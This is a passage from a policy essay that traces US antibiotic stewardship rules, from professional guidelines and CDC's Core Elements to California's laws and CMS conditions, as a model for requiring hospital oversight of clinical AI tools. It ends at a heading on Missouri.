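# Antibiotic stewardship programmes in US hospitals as a precedent for mandated oversight of clinical AI

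## Antibiotics, hospital regulation and clinical AI: the background

An antibiotic stewardship programme is a standing hospital team, with named leaders and authority, that works to improve how clinicians prescribe antibiotics. (Many writers say "antimicrobial stewardship", which also covers antifungal and antiviral drugs.) US hospitals first set up these teams voluntarily, on the advice of professional societies. Between 1997 and 2024, some states began to require them by law, and the best-known hospital accreditor required them in its standards. The federal government made having a programme a condition of Medicare payment and later tied payments to the reporting of antibiotic use.

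In 2026, hospitals still oversee clinical AI, meaning software that uses machine learning to inform or carry out patient care, mostly by choice. Antibiotic stewardship is an obvious American model for making that oversight compulsory. How good a model it is depends on what each antibiotic rule required, who enforced it and whether prescribing changed.

### How one patient's antibiotic can harm another

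A few of the bacteria in a person's body may carry a trait that protects them from a given antibiotic. When the patient takes that drug, it kills the bacteria that lack the trait, including many harmless or useful ones. The survivors then have less competition, and they multiply. They can also pass the resistance traits in their DNA to other germs, as *About Antimicrobial Resistance*, from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explains. Treating pneumonia can therefore leave the patient with resistant gut bacteria that did not cause the pneumonia. The patient may feel well and still pass them on through a nurse's hands or a shared bathroom.

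*Association of Exposure to High-risk Antibiotics in Acute Care Hospitals* covered 642 nursing-home patients, about 58% of whom had received an antibiotic in the 60 days before they enrolled. Those patients had 1.7 times the odds of carrying a multidrug-resistant organism compared with the others, and 3.5 times the odds of carrying vancomycin-resistant *Enterococcus*, a gut bacterium. Sicker people get more antibiotics and also have more chances to pick up bacteria, so some of the link may not be causal even after statistical adjustment. Even so, bacteria spread readily between residents of a nursing home.

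The 2026 edition of CDC's *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats Report* estimates that antimicrobial resistance threats cause 9.7 million infections and 50,800 deaths a year in the United States. Those totals include *Clostridioides difficile* (*C. difficile*), which is not usually drug-resistant but causes infections that antibiotics promote. Without it, the totals are more than 9.3 million infections and 39,000 deaths, according to *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026) in IDSA Reporter, the news outlet of the Infectious Diseases Society of America. Infections common in hospital patients account for over 42,000 of the 50,800 deaths, according to *CDC report shows rise in drug-resistant infections, deaths in US* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service.

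In *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats*, the report's list of pathogens, CDC warns against comparing the new figures directly with its 2019 estimate of 2.8 million infections and 35,000 deaths. Between the two reports, it substantially changed its data sources and methods for every pathogen except one fungus. CDC officials do think that part of the increase is real, but the two totals cannot show whether the stewardship rules of the period worked.

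*C. difficile* inflames the colon and causes diarrhoea, occasionally with fatal complications. It infects almost half a million people in the US each year. Other microbes in a healthy gut protect against it, but antibiotics kill many of them, and the effects can last for several months. According to CDC's *About C. diff*, people are up to ten times more likely to develop the infection while taking an antibiotic and in the month afterwards. Outside the body, the bacterium turns into a spore with a protective coating, which can survive on surfaces for months or years before someone swallows it.

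This suggests that an antibiotic given to one patient might endanger the next patient in the same bed, and in 2016 Daniel Freedberg and colleagues tested that. They studied more than 100,000 pairs of patients who had occupied the same bed consecutively at four New York City hospitals. *C. difficile* infection developed in 0.72% of the second patients when the first had received antibiotics, compared with 0.43% when the first had not. Other differences between the patients accounted for much of that gap. After adjustment for these, the second patient's risk was 22% higher if the first had received antibiotics, as CIDRAP's *Prior bed occupants may raise risk for hospital C diff* reported, which on those base rates is roughly one extra case per thousand patients. The study was observational and the effect is small, but the association held when the researchers excluded pairs in which the first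 patient had recently had *C. difficile*. Antibiotics were also the only risk factor they examined in the first patient that was associated with infection in the second. The drug probably lets the bacterium flourish in people who carry it without symptoms, who then shed more spores.

The third party here never took the drug and had no say in the prescription. The prescriber is thinking of one patient and has a strong reason to treat, because prompt antibiotics save lives in sepsis, the body's extreme response to infection. A rule that simply cut antibiotic use would therefore kill some people. In *What Is Antimicrobial Stewardship?*, Kates (2024) points out that a hospital cannot maximise the benefit of treatment and minimise the risk of resistance at once without first agreeing how to weigh one against the other. Much of the later argument about what to measure and what to pay hospitals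 for stems from that difficulty.

### The gap between approving a drug and supervising its use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell an antibiotic. The company must show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use, and FDA approves the labelling that sets out the disease, the population and the dose. FDA's authority mostly ends there. According to *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, a Congressional Research Service report (Bodie, 2021), FDA regulates the drug and its manufacturer, while each state regulates clinicians and pharmacies. Except in highly restricted circumstances, a licensed physician may prescribe an approved drug without limitation. FDA likewise states in *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* that clinicians generally may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use when they judge it medically appropriate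 for the patient.

This freedom has good uses (more than half of cancer drug use is off-label, and most of that is well accepted). Problems with antibiotic prescribing often occur within the label. A doctor can stay within it and still choose a drug that kills a wide range of bacteria where a narrower one would do, or continue treatment for ten days where five would be enough. CDC's *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2019), the revised version of the agency's template for hospitals, estimates that about 30% of the antibiotics prescribed in US acute care hospitals are unnecessary or suboptimal. Roughly 20% of hospital patients who receive antibiotics suffer a serious adverse effect, so an unneeded prescription also puts the patient at risk for no benefit.

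State medical boards license doctors and deal mainly with complaints about individuals. Neither they nor any federal agency reviews a hospital's daily antibiotic orders, so any supervision must come from the hospital itself. A stewardship team provides this supervision in two main ways. Under preauthorisation, a prescriber must get the team's approval before the pharmacy dispenses certain antibiotics. Under audit and feedback, the team reviews an order after treatment has begun and advises the prescriber to stop, narrow or change it. Both take staff time and require a colleague to question a doctor's judgement, which helps explain why many hospitals did little of either until they were required to.

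### Who can bind a hospital

CDC cannot require hospitals to run stewardship programmes. It publishes guidance and runs the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), the system to which hospitals report infections and antibiotic use, but it cannot fine a hospital or cut off its funding. The states and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays hospitals to treat older, disabled and low-income patients, have that power. Private accreditors also have power over hospitals, part of which comes from CMS.

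Each state licenses its hospitals. Its legislature or health department can attach requirements to the licence, send inspectors and, as a last resort, suspend or revoke the licence. Few officials want to close a town's only hospital over its antibiotic policy, so the threat is weaker in practice than the law suggests.

CMS can influence hospitals in two ways. The first is the condition of participation, a federal health and safety rule that a hospital must meet to be paid by Medicare and Medicaid. A hospital in breach normally gets time to correct the fault, but if it fails to, CMS can end its participation, which very few hospitals could survive. The second is the payment adjustment, in which CMS raises or lowers its payments according to whether a hospital reports certain data or how it scores on certain measures. CMS can apply adjustments routinely because they are a much smaller penalty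 than ending participation.

Accreditors, of which The Joint Commission is the best known, are private bodies that inspect hospitals against their own standards. Their sanction is to withhold or withdraw accreditation, which carries weight because governments rely on it. The Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet* notes that many states accept a Joint Commission inspection in place of their own routine licensing inspection. CMS has a similar arrangement called deemed status.

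According to CMS's *Accrediting Organizations (AOs)*, a hospital that wants to be paid by Medicare can have a state agency survey it on the federal government's behalf, or it can choose an accreditor whose standards CMS has judged to meet or exceed the Medicare conditions. Suppose a hospital chooses the Joint Commission, and the inspectors find that its stewardship programme exists only on paper. The Joint Commission cannot excuse this, because a stewardship programme is a federal condition and only CMS can waive federal conditions, according to the American Society for Health Care Engineering's *Joint Commission Standards Receive Significant Updates* (2025). If the hospital repairs the programme and meets the other requirements, the Joint Commission may recommend it to CMS, and CMS may then "deem" it to comply with the Medicare conditions. If the Joint Commission reaches an adverse decision,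 it sends the documents to CMS.

CMS also checks accreditors' work through random validation surveys and complaint investigations. A hospital that fails a whole condition can temporarily lose its deemed status and come under the state agency's oversight, as ACHC (2026), another accreditor, tells its customers. A private inspector's finding about antibiotics can therefore lead, though only after several steps, to the loss of Medicare payment, the hospital's largest source of income.

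Accreditors may also set requirements beyond the federal minimum. The regulation in eCFR's *General rules for a CMS-approved accreditation program for providers and suppliers* (2015) lets an accreditor recommend deemed status when a hospital complies fully with all the requirements of the approved programme, which would seem to include the extra ones. In principle, an accreditor can therefore make its recommendation depend on a new requirement before CMS has any rule on the subject. A hospital that objected could still choose the state survey, which tests only the federal conditions.

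### Three everyday AI tools

Clinical AI covers a wide range of software, up to agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Three common tools show how differently the law treats different kinds of clinical AI.

Software that calculates a sepsis risk score runs in the background of the electronic health record. It uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data to estimate the chance that the patient has or will soon develop sepsis, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. The hospital usually has some control over the threshold. Setting it too high makes the software miss patients with sepsis, while setting it too low produces so many false alarms that staff learn to ignore the alerts.

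An image-reading device checks a scan, such as a head CT, for signs of bleeding or a blocked artery. It may mark the suspicious area or move the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. Its performance can depend on the scanners and the mix of patients, which differ between hospitals.

A note-drafting system records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the medical note, which the clinician is supposed to correct and sign. The system does not recommend treatment, but if the draft contains a symptom the patient never mentioned and a tired clinician signs it, the next doctor will read that symptom as fact.

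FDA regulates some of these tools as medical devices, but many are not devices under the law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including administrative software and some decision support whose reasoning a clinician can independently review. Software that analyses medical images is still a device, so the image reader needs FDA authorisation, while a system that only drafts notes generally does not. FDA authorised one sepsis score, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024, but a score from the health-record company Epic had already spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation.

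Writers have compared antibiotic stewardship with oversight of clinical AI since at least 2020, when a proposal for "algorithmic stewardship" appeared. They compare them because in both fields a company sells a finished product nationally, with or without federal clearance, and its safety then depends on how each hospital uses it. No review of the product can catch an antibiotic that a doctor continues for a week too long, or a sepsis alert that goes off so often that nurses stop reading it.

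### The antibiotic instruments in order

- **1997:** Two professional societies publish joint guidelines on preventing resistance in hospitals.
- **2006:** California passes the first state law on how hospitals oversee antibiotic use.
- **2007:** The same two societies publish guidelines for building a hospital stewardship programme.
- **2014:** CDC publishes its Core Elements, and California passes a second, stricter law.
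- **2015:** A White House action plan sets the goal of Core Elements in every federally funded hospital.
- **2016:** Missouri passes a law requiring hospitals to have stewardship programmes.
- **2017:** The Joint Commission's stewardship standard takes effect.
- **2019:** CMS makes a stewardship programme a condition of participation, and CDC revises the Core Elements.
- **2023:** The Joint Commission's expanded standard takes effect.
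- **2024:** Medicare begins to tie payment to the reporting of antibiotic use and resistance through NHSN.

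## Voluntary guidelines and the CDC template, 1997 to 2014

Professional societies set out what a stewardship programme should be well before any regulator asked for one. In 1997 the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America (SHEA), whose members work on preventing infections in hospitals, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) published *Guidelines for the Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Hospitals* (Shlaes, Gerding and colleagues, 1997). The guidelines addressed hospitals of every size, whether or not they had noticed a problem. They advised hospitals to monitor resistance and antibiotic use, write policies to control that use, isolate patients who carried resistant organisms, and measure whether the policies worked. They also suggested that a laboratory could leave a powerful drug such as imipenem off its report unless the bacterium resisted other drugs, so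 that doctors would be less likely to prescribe it.

Much of the 1997 paper was an appeal to hospital managers. Infection control committees had struggled with resistance for years, and many of their members felt that management did not support them. Shlaes and colleagues wrote that without this support, neither their own recommendations nor those of local committees would be any use. They argued that managers should be accountable for enforcing the committees' policies. The societies could not compel managers to do this, so they made a financial argument instead, pointing out that patients with resistant infections stay longer and cost more to treat.

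In January 2007 the two societies released a second guideline, this one on how to build a stewardship programme. It named an infectious disease physician and a pharmacist as the core team members, and preauthorisation and audit with feedback as the two core methods. Healio's *New guidelines assist with antimicrobial stewardship efforts* (2007) presented appropriate antibiotic treatment as a matter of patient safety, which was an easier argument to make to doctors than saving money.

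After CDC published its template, the societies issued another guideline, *Implementing an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* (Barlam, Cosgrove and colleagues, 2016). It left the structure of the team to the earlier documents and graded the evidence for what a team might do. Only five of its 28 recommendations were strong, and none rested on high-quality evidence. One strong recommendation was that every programme should use preauthorisation, audit and feedback, or both. The guideline advised against relying on lectures and pamphlets alone. IDSA stated that following it was voluntary and that the clinician had the final decision about each patient, so a hospital could ignore all three guidelines without breaking any rule.

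### The seven Core Elements

CDC published its template in March 2014, along with new data on hospital prescribing. *Vital Signs* (Fridkin, Baggs and colleagues, 2014) reported that 56% of patients discharged from 323 hospitals in 2010 had received an antibiotic. Reviewers also examined 296 treatment cases at 36 hospitals and judged that prescribers could have done better in 37% of them. The 37% figure is not a national rate of unnecessary prescribing, since the reviewers looked at only two situations (urinary infections in patients without a catheter, and intravenous vancomycin) in a convenience sample of hospitals, and most of the faults they found concerned diagnostic testing.

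Among 26 wards with a similar mix of medical and surgical patients, those near the top of the range used three times as much antibiotic as those near the bottom. For fluoroquinolones, a class of broad-spectrum drugs, the difference was eightfold. Some wards presumably had sicker patients, and hospitals stock different drugs, but Fridkin and colleagues thought prescribing habits probably explained part of these differences.

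CDC recommended that all hospitals set up a programme with at least seven elements, which it described in *Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2014):

1. Leadership commitment: managers give the programme staff, money and computing support. This can take the form of a written statement of support, stewardship duties in job descriptions, or time set aside for the work.
2. Accountability: one named leader answers for the programme's results. CDC noted that physicians had done this job well.
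3. Drug expertise: one named pharmacist leads the work of improving antibiotic use.
4. Action: the hospital carries out at least one measure to improve prescribing. It might choose preauthorisation, audit and feedback, or a "time-out", in which the treating doctors themselves reconsider each antibiotic after 48 hours.
5. Tracking: the programme monitors prescribing and resistance. A common unit is the day of therapy, by which a patient who takes two antibiotics for ten days counts as 20.
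6. Reporting: the programme regularly gives those figures to doctors, nurses and other staff.
7. Education: the programme teaches clinicians about resistance and good prescribing.

Some of the elements were much harder to meet than others. Hospitals already had pharmacy and therapeutics committees, which decide what drugs to stock, and the easiest way to create a stewardship programme would have been to rename one. CDC ruled this out for a committee that did only its traditional work. The action element was much easier to meet because it required only one measure. CDC's example was the time-out, a review that prescribers can lead themselves without an outside expert. Barlam and colleagues later found little published evidence on prescriber-led reviews, and thought them likely to have minimal impact unless something prompted or forced the doctor to carry them out. A hospital could therefore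 fully meet the element with a measure that had almost no effect.

### One patient's antibiotic, step by step

A teaching case in the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Antimicrobial Stewardship* (2024), with a commentary by James Cutrell and James Sanders, shows how preauthorisation works. An 89-year-old patient arrives at hospital confused. The admitting doctor suspects sepsis from a urinary infection and orders meropenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic. The order goes onto a list of prescriptions awaiting approval, and an infectious diseases pharmacist phones the doctor.

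The pharmacist doubts that the patient has a urinary infection, because the urine test is unremarkable and the white cell count is not raised. The patient also has none of the risk factors that would justify such a broad drug under the hospital's guidance. Hospital laboratory records show that ceftriaxone, a narrower drug, works well against the usual urinary bacteria. The doctor concedes that another drug might work but refuses to change the order, because a bad outcome would be the doctor's responsibility. Under the hospital's protocol, the disagreement goes to the stewardship programme's medical director. The director reads the record, agrees with the pharmacist and phones the doctor, who accepts ceftriaxone.

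The published case stops there, but the patient would still be on an antibiotic that may be unnecessary. After 48 to 72 hours the laboratory will usually have a urine culture result, and someone should review the prescription. CDC gave doctors four questions to ask at this review. Does the patient have an infection that antibiotics will treat? If so, are the drug, dose and route right? Would a more targeted drug work? How long should treatment last?

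If the culture grows nothing, the team will probably advise stopping the ceftriaxone and looking for another cause of the confusion. If it grows a bacterium that a narrower drug can kill, and the patient can swallow, the team may suggest tablets and a date for the last dose. In many hospitals, pharmacists automatically switch patients from drip to tablet for some drugs that the gut absorbs well. The patient then no longer needs an intravenous line for the antibiotic, and such lines carry risks.

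A positive urine culture can be hard to act on, because many patients who receive antibiotics for a urinary infection only have harmless bacteria in their urine. Doctors normally tell the difference by asking about symptoms, but a delirious patient may be unable to answer, so a careful doctor and a careful pharmacist could disagree about the same result.

In a hospital that relied on audit and feedback, this patient would have received the meropenem straight away, and the pharmacist would have called later. *Frequency of empiric antibiotic de-escalation in an acute care hospital* describes the long-running programme at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center in North Carolina. Three times a week, a pharmacist reviewed the records of patients on a computer-generated list. The list covered patients who were taking certain antibiotics, had certain infections, or had bacteria growing in blood or another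 normally sterile fluid. The pharmacist phoned the prescriber to suggest any improvements, including a narrower drug where it seemed safe.

### Time, delay and refusal

Preauthorisation requires a qualified person to be available by phone whenever a doctor wants a restricted drug. This is hard to arrange overnight, so hospitals often release the drug and settle the approval the next day, according to Barlam and colleagues. In one comparison they cite, a dedicated pharmacist and senior physician gave appropriate recommendations 87% of the time, compared with 47% for the specialist trainees who covered evenings and weekends. A slow approval could delay treatment for a patient with sepsis, though the studies Barlam and colleagues reviewed found no harm to patients from preauthorisation.

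Doctors can also get around the rule. Some describe the patient in a way that will win approval, and others order an unrestricted drug. When one hospital restricted cephalosporins, a large family of antibiotics, its doctors used more imipenem instead. One resistant bacterium became less common, but the incidence of imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* rose by 69%. A team that restricts one drug therefore has to monitor the use of other drugs and resistance to them.

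Audit and feedback also takes a lot of staff time, but the team can choose when to do it. A small hospital that could never staff an approval line might manage reviews on three mornings a week. By the time of the review, the reviewer has laboratory results and can advise on how long treatment should last, which preauthorisation hardly addresses. But the patient has already had the drug for two or three days, and if they are improving, the doctor may not want to change anything.

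The two methods differ most when a doctor disagrees with the pharmacist. Under preauthorisation, the pharmacy has not yet dispensed the drug, so the disagreement has to go to someone more senior, as it did with the meropenem. Under audit and feedback, the doctor can reject the pharmacist's advice and continue the treatment. In a multicentre study that Barlam and colleagues describe, reviewers judged 27% of antibiotic courses unjustified, and clinicians accepted two-thirds of the recommendations to change or stop them. That left roughly one course in eleven that reviewers judged unjustified but could not change.

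Even so, programmes seem to prefer advice over enforcement, at least in paediatrics. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* reports a later survey of US children's programmes. Of the 60 that named a main strategy, 32 chose audit and feedback, 25 used a mixture and three relied mainly on preauthorisation, though most of those that chose audit and feedback also restricted certain drugs. Of the programmes that did any auditing, 64% used "handshake stewardship", in which the team visits the wards and gives its advice in person.

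### What prescribers objected to

Some of the early hostility to stewardship was about money. Tamar Barlam, who co-led the 2016 guideline, told Infection Control Today that stewardship had at first focused more on cutting costs. Physicians reacted badly because they often felt that the newest and most expensive drug was best for the patient. A doctor who suspects that a pharmacist is calling to save money has little reason to listen to the pharmacist's views on resistance.

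Other objections were about control. The doctor in the meropenem case complained of pharmacists "acting like antibiotic police", but accepted the pharmacist's advice when it came from a physician. Cutrell and Sanders consider this a serious problem for the programme as well as a discourtesy. They think repeated encounters like this wear stewardship pharmacists down and contribute to some of them leaving the field. They want physician leaders to defend the pharmacist openly instead of keeping the peace.

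In research on an established paediatric stewardship programme, prescribers minded the threat to their efficiency more than the threat to their autonomy. A doctor with many patients to see may accept the approval rule and still resent waiting for someone to call back.

This finding comes from a programme that prescribers already knew. Doctors who have worked under approval rules for years may have stopped noticing the loss of control, and a hospital introducing such rules for the first time could well meet more objections on principle. But if delay is the main grievance, a hospital can reduce it. Barlam and colleagues describe a hospital that built a computer system to approve restricted drugs for defined uses at any hour, so that doctors did not have to interrupt their work to phone for approval.

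### How far the voluntary stage reached

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national system of hospitals, so it could spread new practices more easily than most organisations. In 2010 it began a stewardship initiative that supplied sample policies, teaching materials and data dashboards. It let each medical centre choose which measures to adopt, according to *Collaboration on antimicrobial stewardship practices amongst university health systems*.

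Two years later, researchers sent a web-based survey to 130 VA inpatient facilities. Becker's Infection Control & Clinical Quality, a trade magazine, reported in its July 2016 issue that only 29 of them (22%) had a formal policy establishing a programme and 12 (9%) had an approved business plan for one. Forty-nine facilities (38%) had a stewardship team, so at least 20 teams were working without a formal policy, which would have made it harder to press their advice when a senior surgeon declined it.

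For US hospitals as a whole, there was hardly any information. One attempt at a national survey went to more than 5,000 hospital pharmacy directors, and only 7% replied. CDC solved the problem by adding 15 stewardship questions to a form that hospitals already had to complete, the annual survey for its reporting system, NHSN. Medicare pays hospitals in full only if they take part in NHSN, so nearly every acute care hospital answered. Pollack, van Santen and colleagues (2016), in *Antibiotic Stewardship Programs in U.S. Acute Care Hospitals*, analysed the replies from 4,184 hospitals about their practices in 2014. They found that 1,642 hospitals, or 39%, reported all seven elements. (A later analysis of the same annual survey puts the 2014 figure at 41%, according to *Top publications for advancing state and local health department antimicrobial stewardship programs*.)

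All seven elements were in place at 56% of hospitals with more than 200 beds, 22% of those with 50 beds or fewer, and 18% of critical access hospitals, the small and mostly rural hospitals that have their own Medicare conditions. The share ranged from 7% to 58% across states and was highest in California, then the only state with a law requiring stewardship. But in ten states without such a law, at least half of the hospitals also reported every element.

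Most hospitals were already trying to improve prescribing, with 94% reporting at least one action and 87% having a pharmacist responsible for the work. Fewer had the parts that keep a programme going. Only 60% reported any commitment from the hospital's leadership, 62% had provided education in the past year, and 37% measured antibiotic use in days of therapy, the unit CDC needed to compare hospitals. Programmes that had a leader were more often led by a pharmacist than a physician, which may have been awkward in hospitals where doctors reacted like the one in the meropenem case.

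Hospitals reported all of this themselves, and nobody checked it. The person who filled in the form was usually an infection control specialist, who might not have known what the pharmacy was doing. Others may have given the answer they thought CDC wanted. Pollack and colleagues acknowledged that the errors could have made the results too high or too low. Overstatement seems more likely because a federal agency was asking, so the true figure is probably lower than 39%.

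After adjustment for other factors, surveyed hospitals whose management had issued a written statement of support were seven times as likely to report all seven elements as hospitals without one. Hospitals that paid staff for stewardship work were only 1.5 times as likely to do so as those that did not. This difference needs careful interpretation. The researchers were somewhat surprised by it and took it as encouragement for small hospitals, which can issue a statement even when they cannot afford a salary.

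Part of the effect, however, comes from how CDC defined the elements. Leadership commitment is one of the seven, and in the survey a hospital could meet it only with a written statement or salary support. By the survey's counts, at most a fifth of the hospitals without a statement had salary support, so the rest could not have met all seven elements. A statement may still help a team, and managers who sign one may be those who would support stewardship anyway, but the figure does not show that signing a statement is enough to give a hospital a working programme.

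### Something to cite and something to count

CDC intended the Core Elements as guidance rather than a regulation. It wrote that "there is no single template" for a programme and that some items on its checklist might not be feasible in every hospital. But other bodies soon began to use the Core Elements as the definition of a programme. The White House plan of March 2015 called for Medicare to require programmes based on them, and in November 2015 the Joint Commission proposed an accreditation standard that drew largely on the same list. In 2017 the Department of Defense required its own hospitals to have programmes that included the Core Elements (Lynch, Tribble and Mende, 2023, *DoD Adherence to CDC Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs*).

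The societies' guidelines would have been much harder to use in this way. The 2016 revision runs to 27 journal pages of graded recommendations, most of them weak, and leaves the final decision to the clinician. An inspector cannot easily establish whether a hospital has complied with a document like that. By contrast, the main text of the Core Elements takes up about ten pages, and CDC attached a checklist of 39 yes-or-no questions. An inspector with no training in infectious diseases can ask who leads the programme and whether prescribers received a report on antibiotic use. Since CDC had already defined the elements, each rule-maker could also cite them without reopening the argument about what a programme was. (In 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI tried something similar with a short set of elements for overseeing clinical AI.)

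A common list also let CDC ask thousands of hospitals the same questions and repeat them in later years. Officials could then see what share of hospitals had a full programme, which states lagged, and which element was most often missing. Without a count like this, they would have had little way to judge progress toward the national goal of a programme in every hospital.

The count covered a hospital's arrangements, not its prescribing. Pollack and colleagues said that they had not measured whether the programmes worked, and that a hospital might do very well even if it lacked some of the elements. Data on antibiotic use were scarce. When Fridkin and colleagues compared use between wards in 2014, only 19 hospitals had sent figures to NHSN that had passed CDC's validation.

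## State laws: California, Missouri and others

California hospitals had been legally required to examine their own antibiotic use for about six years when CDC published its Core Elements in 2014. The requirement came from one clause of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 739* (2006), a law on infections that patients catch in hospital. The legislature estimated that about 240,000 patients a year caught such infections in California, at a cost of $3.1 billion. Most of the bill's text concerns catheters, ventilators, surgical wounds and influenza.

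### A process for "judicious use"

The California Legislature gave the state health department until January 2008 to require general hospitals to set up a process for "evaluating the judicious use of antibiotics". Staff and committees involved in quality improvement would jointly monitor the results. The legislature did not define "judicious" or specify who should run the process, how often it should take place, or what should happen if a hospital found that its doctors prescribed badly. A hospital whose pharmacy committee briefly reviewed antibiotic purchases once a year could plausibly have claimed to comply.

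Other parts of the same law were much more exact. Hospitals that used central venous catheters had to calculate bloodstream infection rates for each type of intensive care unit, relative to the number of days that catheters were in place. They also had to report to the state every year on whether they followed certain preventive practices, and the department had to publish their answers. One of those practices was giving antibiotics around the time of surgery to prevent infection.

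National guidelines already covered antibiotic doses for surgery, so the state could ask hospitals whether they followed those guidelines. But the two societies did not publish their guideline on building a stewardship programme for everyday antibiotic prescribing until January 2007, four months after the governor signed SB 739. The legislature may have been vague partly because it had no accepted description of a programme to cite.

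Kavita Trivedi, a physician who worked on the state health department's stewardship initiative, called the law "very nonspecific" in MDedge's *Progress Report Positive Under California Antimicrobial Use Law*, and noted that it did not contain the words "stewardship program". Enforcement was also weak. In California it is a crime for a hospital to break the rules attached to its licence, and SB 739 extended this to the new duties, according to the bill's official digest. But Trivedi and Rosenberg (2011) pointed out in *The State of Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs in California* that the law contained nothing specific on hospitals that ignored the antibiotic clause. From 2009 the department's inspectors had to check whether hospitals followed their own infection-prevention policies, but they would have had no standard for judging a hospital's answers about antibiotics.

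### What California hospitals reported

Trivedi and Jon Rosenberg, a colleague at the department, began a web-based survey of hospitals' stewardship efforts in May 2010. They invited all 422 of the state's general acute care hospital campuses and received usable answers from 223, or 53%. *The State of Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs in California* (Trivedi and Rosenberg, 2013) reports the final results. Half of the respondents described a current stewardship programme, and another 30% were planning one. The remaining 20% had no plans or did not know whether a programme existed. These hospitals most often cited a shortage of staff (47%), a lack of money (42%) or the lack of a formal proposal (42%).

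The responding hospitals were representative of the state's hospitals by region, but not by size or by how rural they were. Hospitals with a programme also had more reason to answer a survey about programmes. If none of the campuses that did not respond had a programme, the true share with one would have been about a quarter.

Of the 135 hospitals that answered a question about the law's influence, 22% (about 30) said SB 739 had influenced the start of their programme. Trivedi and Rosenberg concluded that the law appeared to have helped start "many" programmes and that other states and the nation should adopt something similar. The survey offers only limited support for that recommendation, because it had no figures from before the law for comparison and relied on hospitals' own accounts of their motives. Trivedi and Rosenberg also worked for the department responsible for carrying out the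 law.

Still, 30 hospitals is a fair result for one vague sentence that was hardly enforced. Trivedi attributed it to the law helping hospital administrators focus on stewardship and find money for it. This fits the professional societies' complaint in 1997 that infection committees lacked managers' support. A pharmacist who wanted four paid hours a week for stewardship could now tell the chief executive that state law required the hospital to take some action.

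Community hospitals made up 73% of the survey's respondents, and many had programmes. This weakened the common assumption that such programmes were suited mainly to academic medical centres, the source of most published accounts. In early results from 213 hospitals, 61% of those with a programme used preauthorisation and 41% used audit and feedback.

### What the second law added

California's advisory committee on hospital infections, created by SB 739, recommended in February 2011 that each hospital's stewardship physician and pharmacist take a formal course. The course was still only recommended three years later, according to Healio's *Antimicrobial stewardship: California and beyond* (2014). In September 2014 the state enacted SB 1311, which gave hospitals until 1 July 2015 to meet a longer list of duties. The final wording is in the California Legislature's *CA Health and Safety Code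 Section 1288.85*.

| | SB 739 (2006) | SB 1311 (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | A process for evaluating the judicious use of antibiotics | A stewardship policy that follows federal and professional guidelines and includes the 2006 process |
| Team | None | A multidisciplinary committee, subcommittee or workgroup under a physician's supervision |
| Expertise | None | At least one physician or pharmacist with training in stewardship |
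| Who sees the results | Quality-improvement staff and committees inside the hospital | Each appropriate quality-improvement committee inside the hospital |
| Antibiotic data sent to the state | None, apart from practice on surgical doses | No new requirement |

An inspector could now ask to see a written policy, a list of committee members and a training certificate. A hospital without a committee was in breach, and the inspector did not have to decide what "judicious" meant.

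California's bill originally called for someone who had attended training specifically on stewardship. A June 2014 draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1311* (2014) would also have accepted "professional experience", which almost any hospital doctor could claim after years of prescribing antibiotics. The final law, in the California Legislature's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, dropped that phrase and accepted only prior training or attendance at continuing education programmes, such as those run by CDC or SHEA. This was weaker than the advisory committee's recommendation that both a physician and a pharmacist take a course.

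The reference to guidelines widened the law the most, but it is also the hardest part to interpret. A policy "in accordance with" federal guidelines would presumably have to reflect the Core Elements. But these were only advice, and the law did not make clear whether a hospital that skipped one was in breach or had used the flexibility CDC offered. The law also did not require hospitals to use any particular method, pay anyone for the work or measure antibiotic use.

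SB 1311 also set no deadline for updating a policy when the guidelines changed. A 2015 nursing-home bill would have given facilities three months, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's analysis, *SB 361* (2015). The analysis criticised that bill for not requiring a committee and suggested copying SB 1311, the hospital law passed within the previous year.

### Penalties and help in California

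The California Department of Public Health told hospitals about the new law in a letter, *AFL 14-36* (2014), which directed questions to the department's licensing offices. The maximum penalty was the general one for breaking hospital licensing rules, which the June 2014 draft's digest described as a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $1,000, time in a county jail, or both. A $1,000 fine is trivial for a hospital, and it seems unlikely that a prosecutor would seek to jail an administrator over a missing committee. Losing its licence was a more serious threat to a hospital, but the state would rarely want to revoke one. The text of the law does not show whether officials ever used these powers.

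Much of the California Department of Public Health's visible effort went into helping hospitals comply. CDC awarded the department's infection programme a five-year grant for stewardship work, and in November 2014 the department invited hospitals to join a statewide group that would help them set up or improve their programmes. It also runs a voluntary honour roll, which more than a third of the state's hospital programmes have joined.

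Drug Topics' *California mandates antimicrobial stewardship* described the law as essential, unfunded and compulsory. Small hospitals needed the most help. Christine Antczak, a pharmacy supervisor at an 88-bed hospital in Tracy, told the magazine that a small hospital probably has no physician or pharmacist trained in infectious diseases and cannot afford to hire one. SB 1311 made some allowance for this by letting staff pharmacists qualify through continuing education.

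The share of California hospitals with all seven Core Elements rose significantly between 2014 and 2015, according to a study by Kyle Rizzo and colleagues at the state health department that Healio (2017) reported. The timing is consistent with an effect of SB 1311, which required hospitals to comply by the middle of 2015. But California already had the highest share of any state in 2014, before that deadline, and CDC's template and the White House plan were promoting stewardship in hospitals nationwide. Without a comparison with similar hospitals in other states, we cannot tell how much the statute contributed to the rise.

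### Missouri's programme duty and its delayed reporting rule

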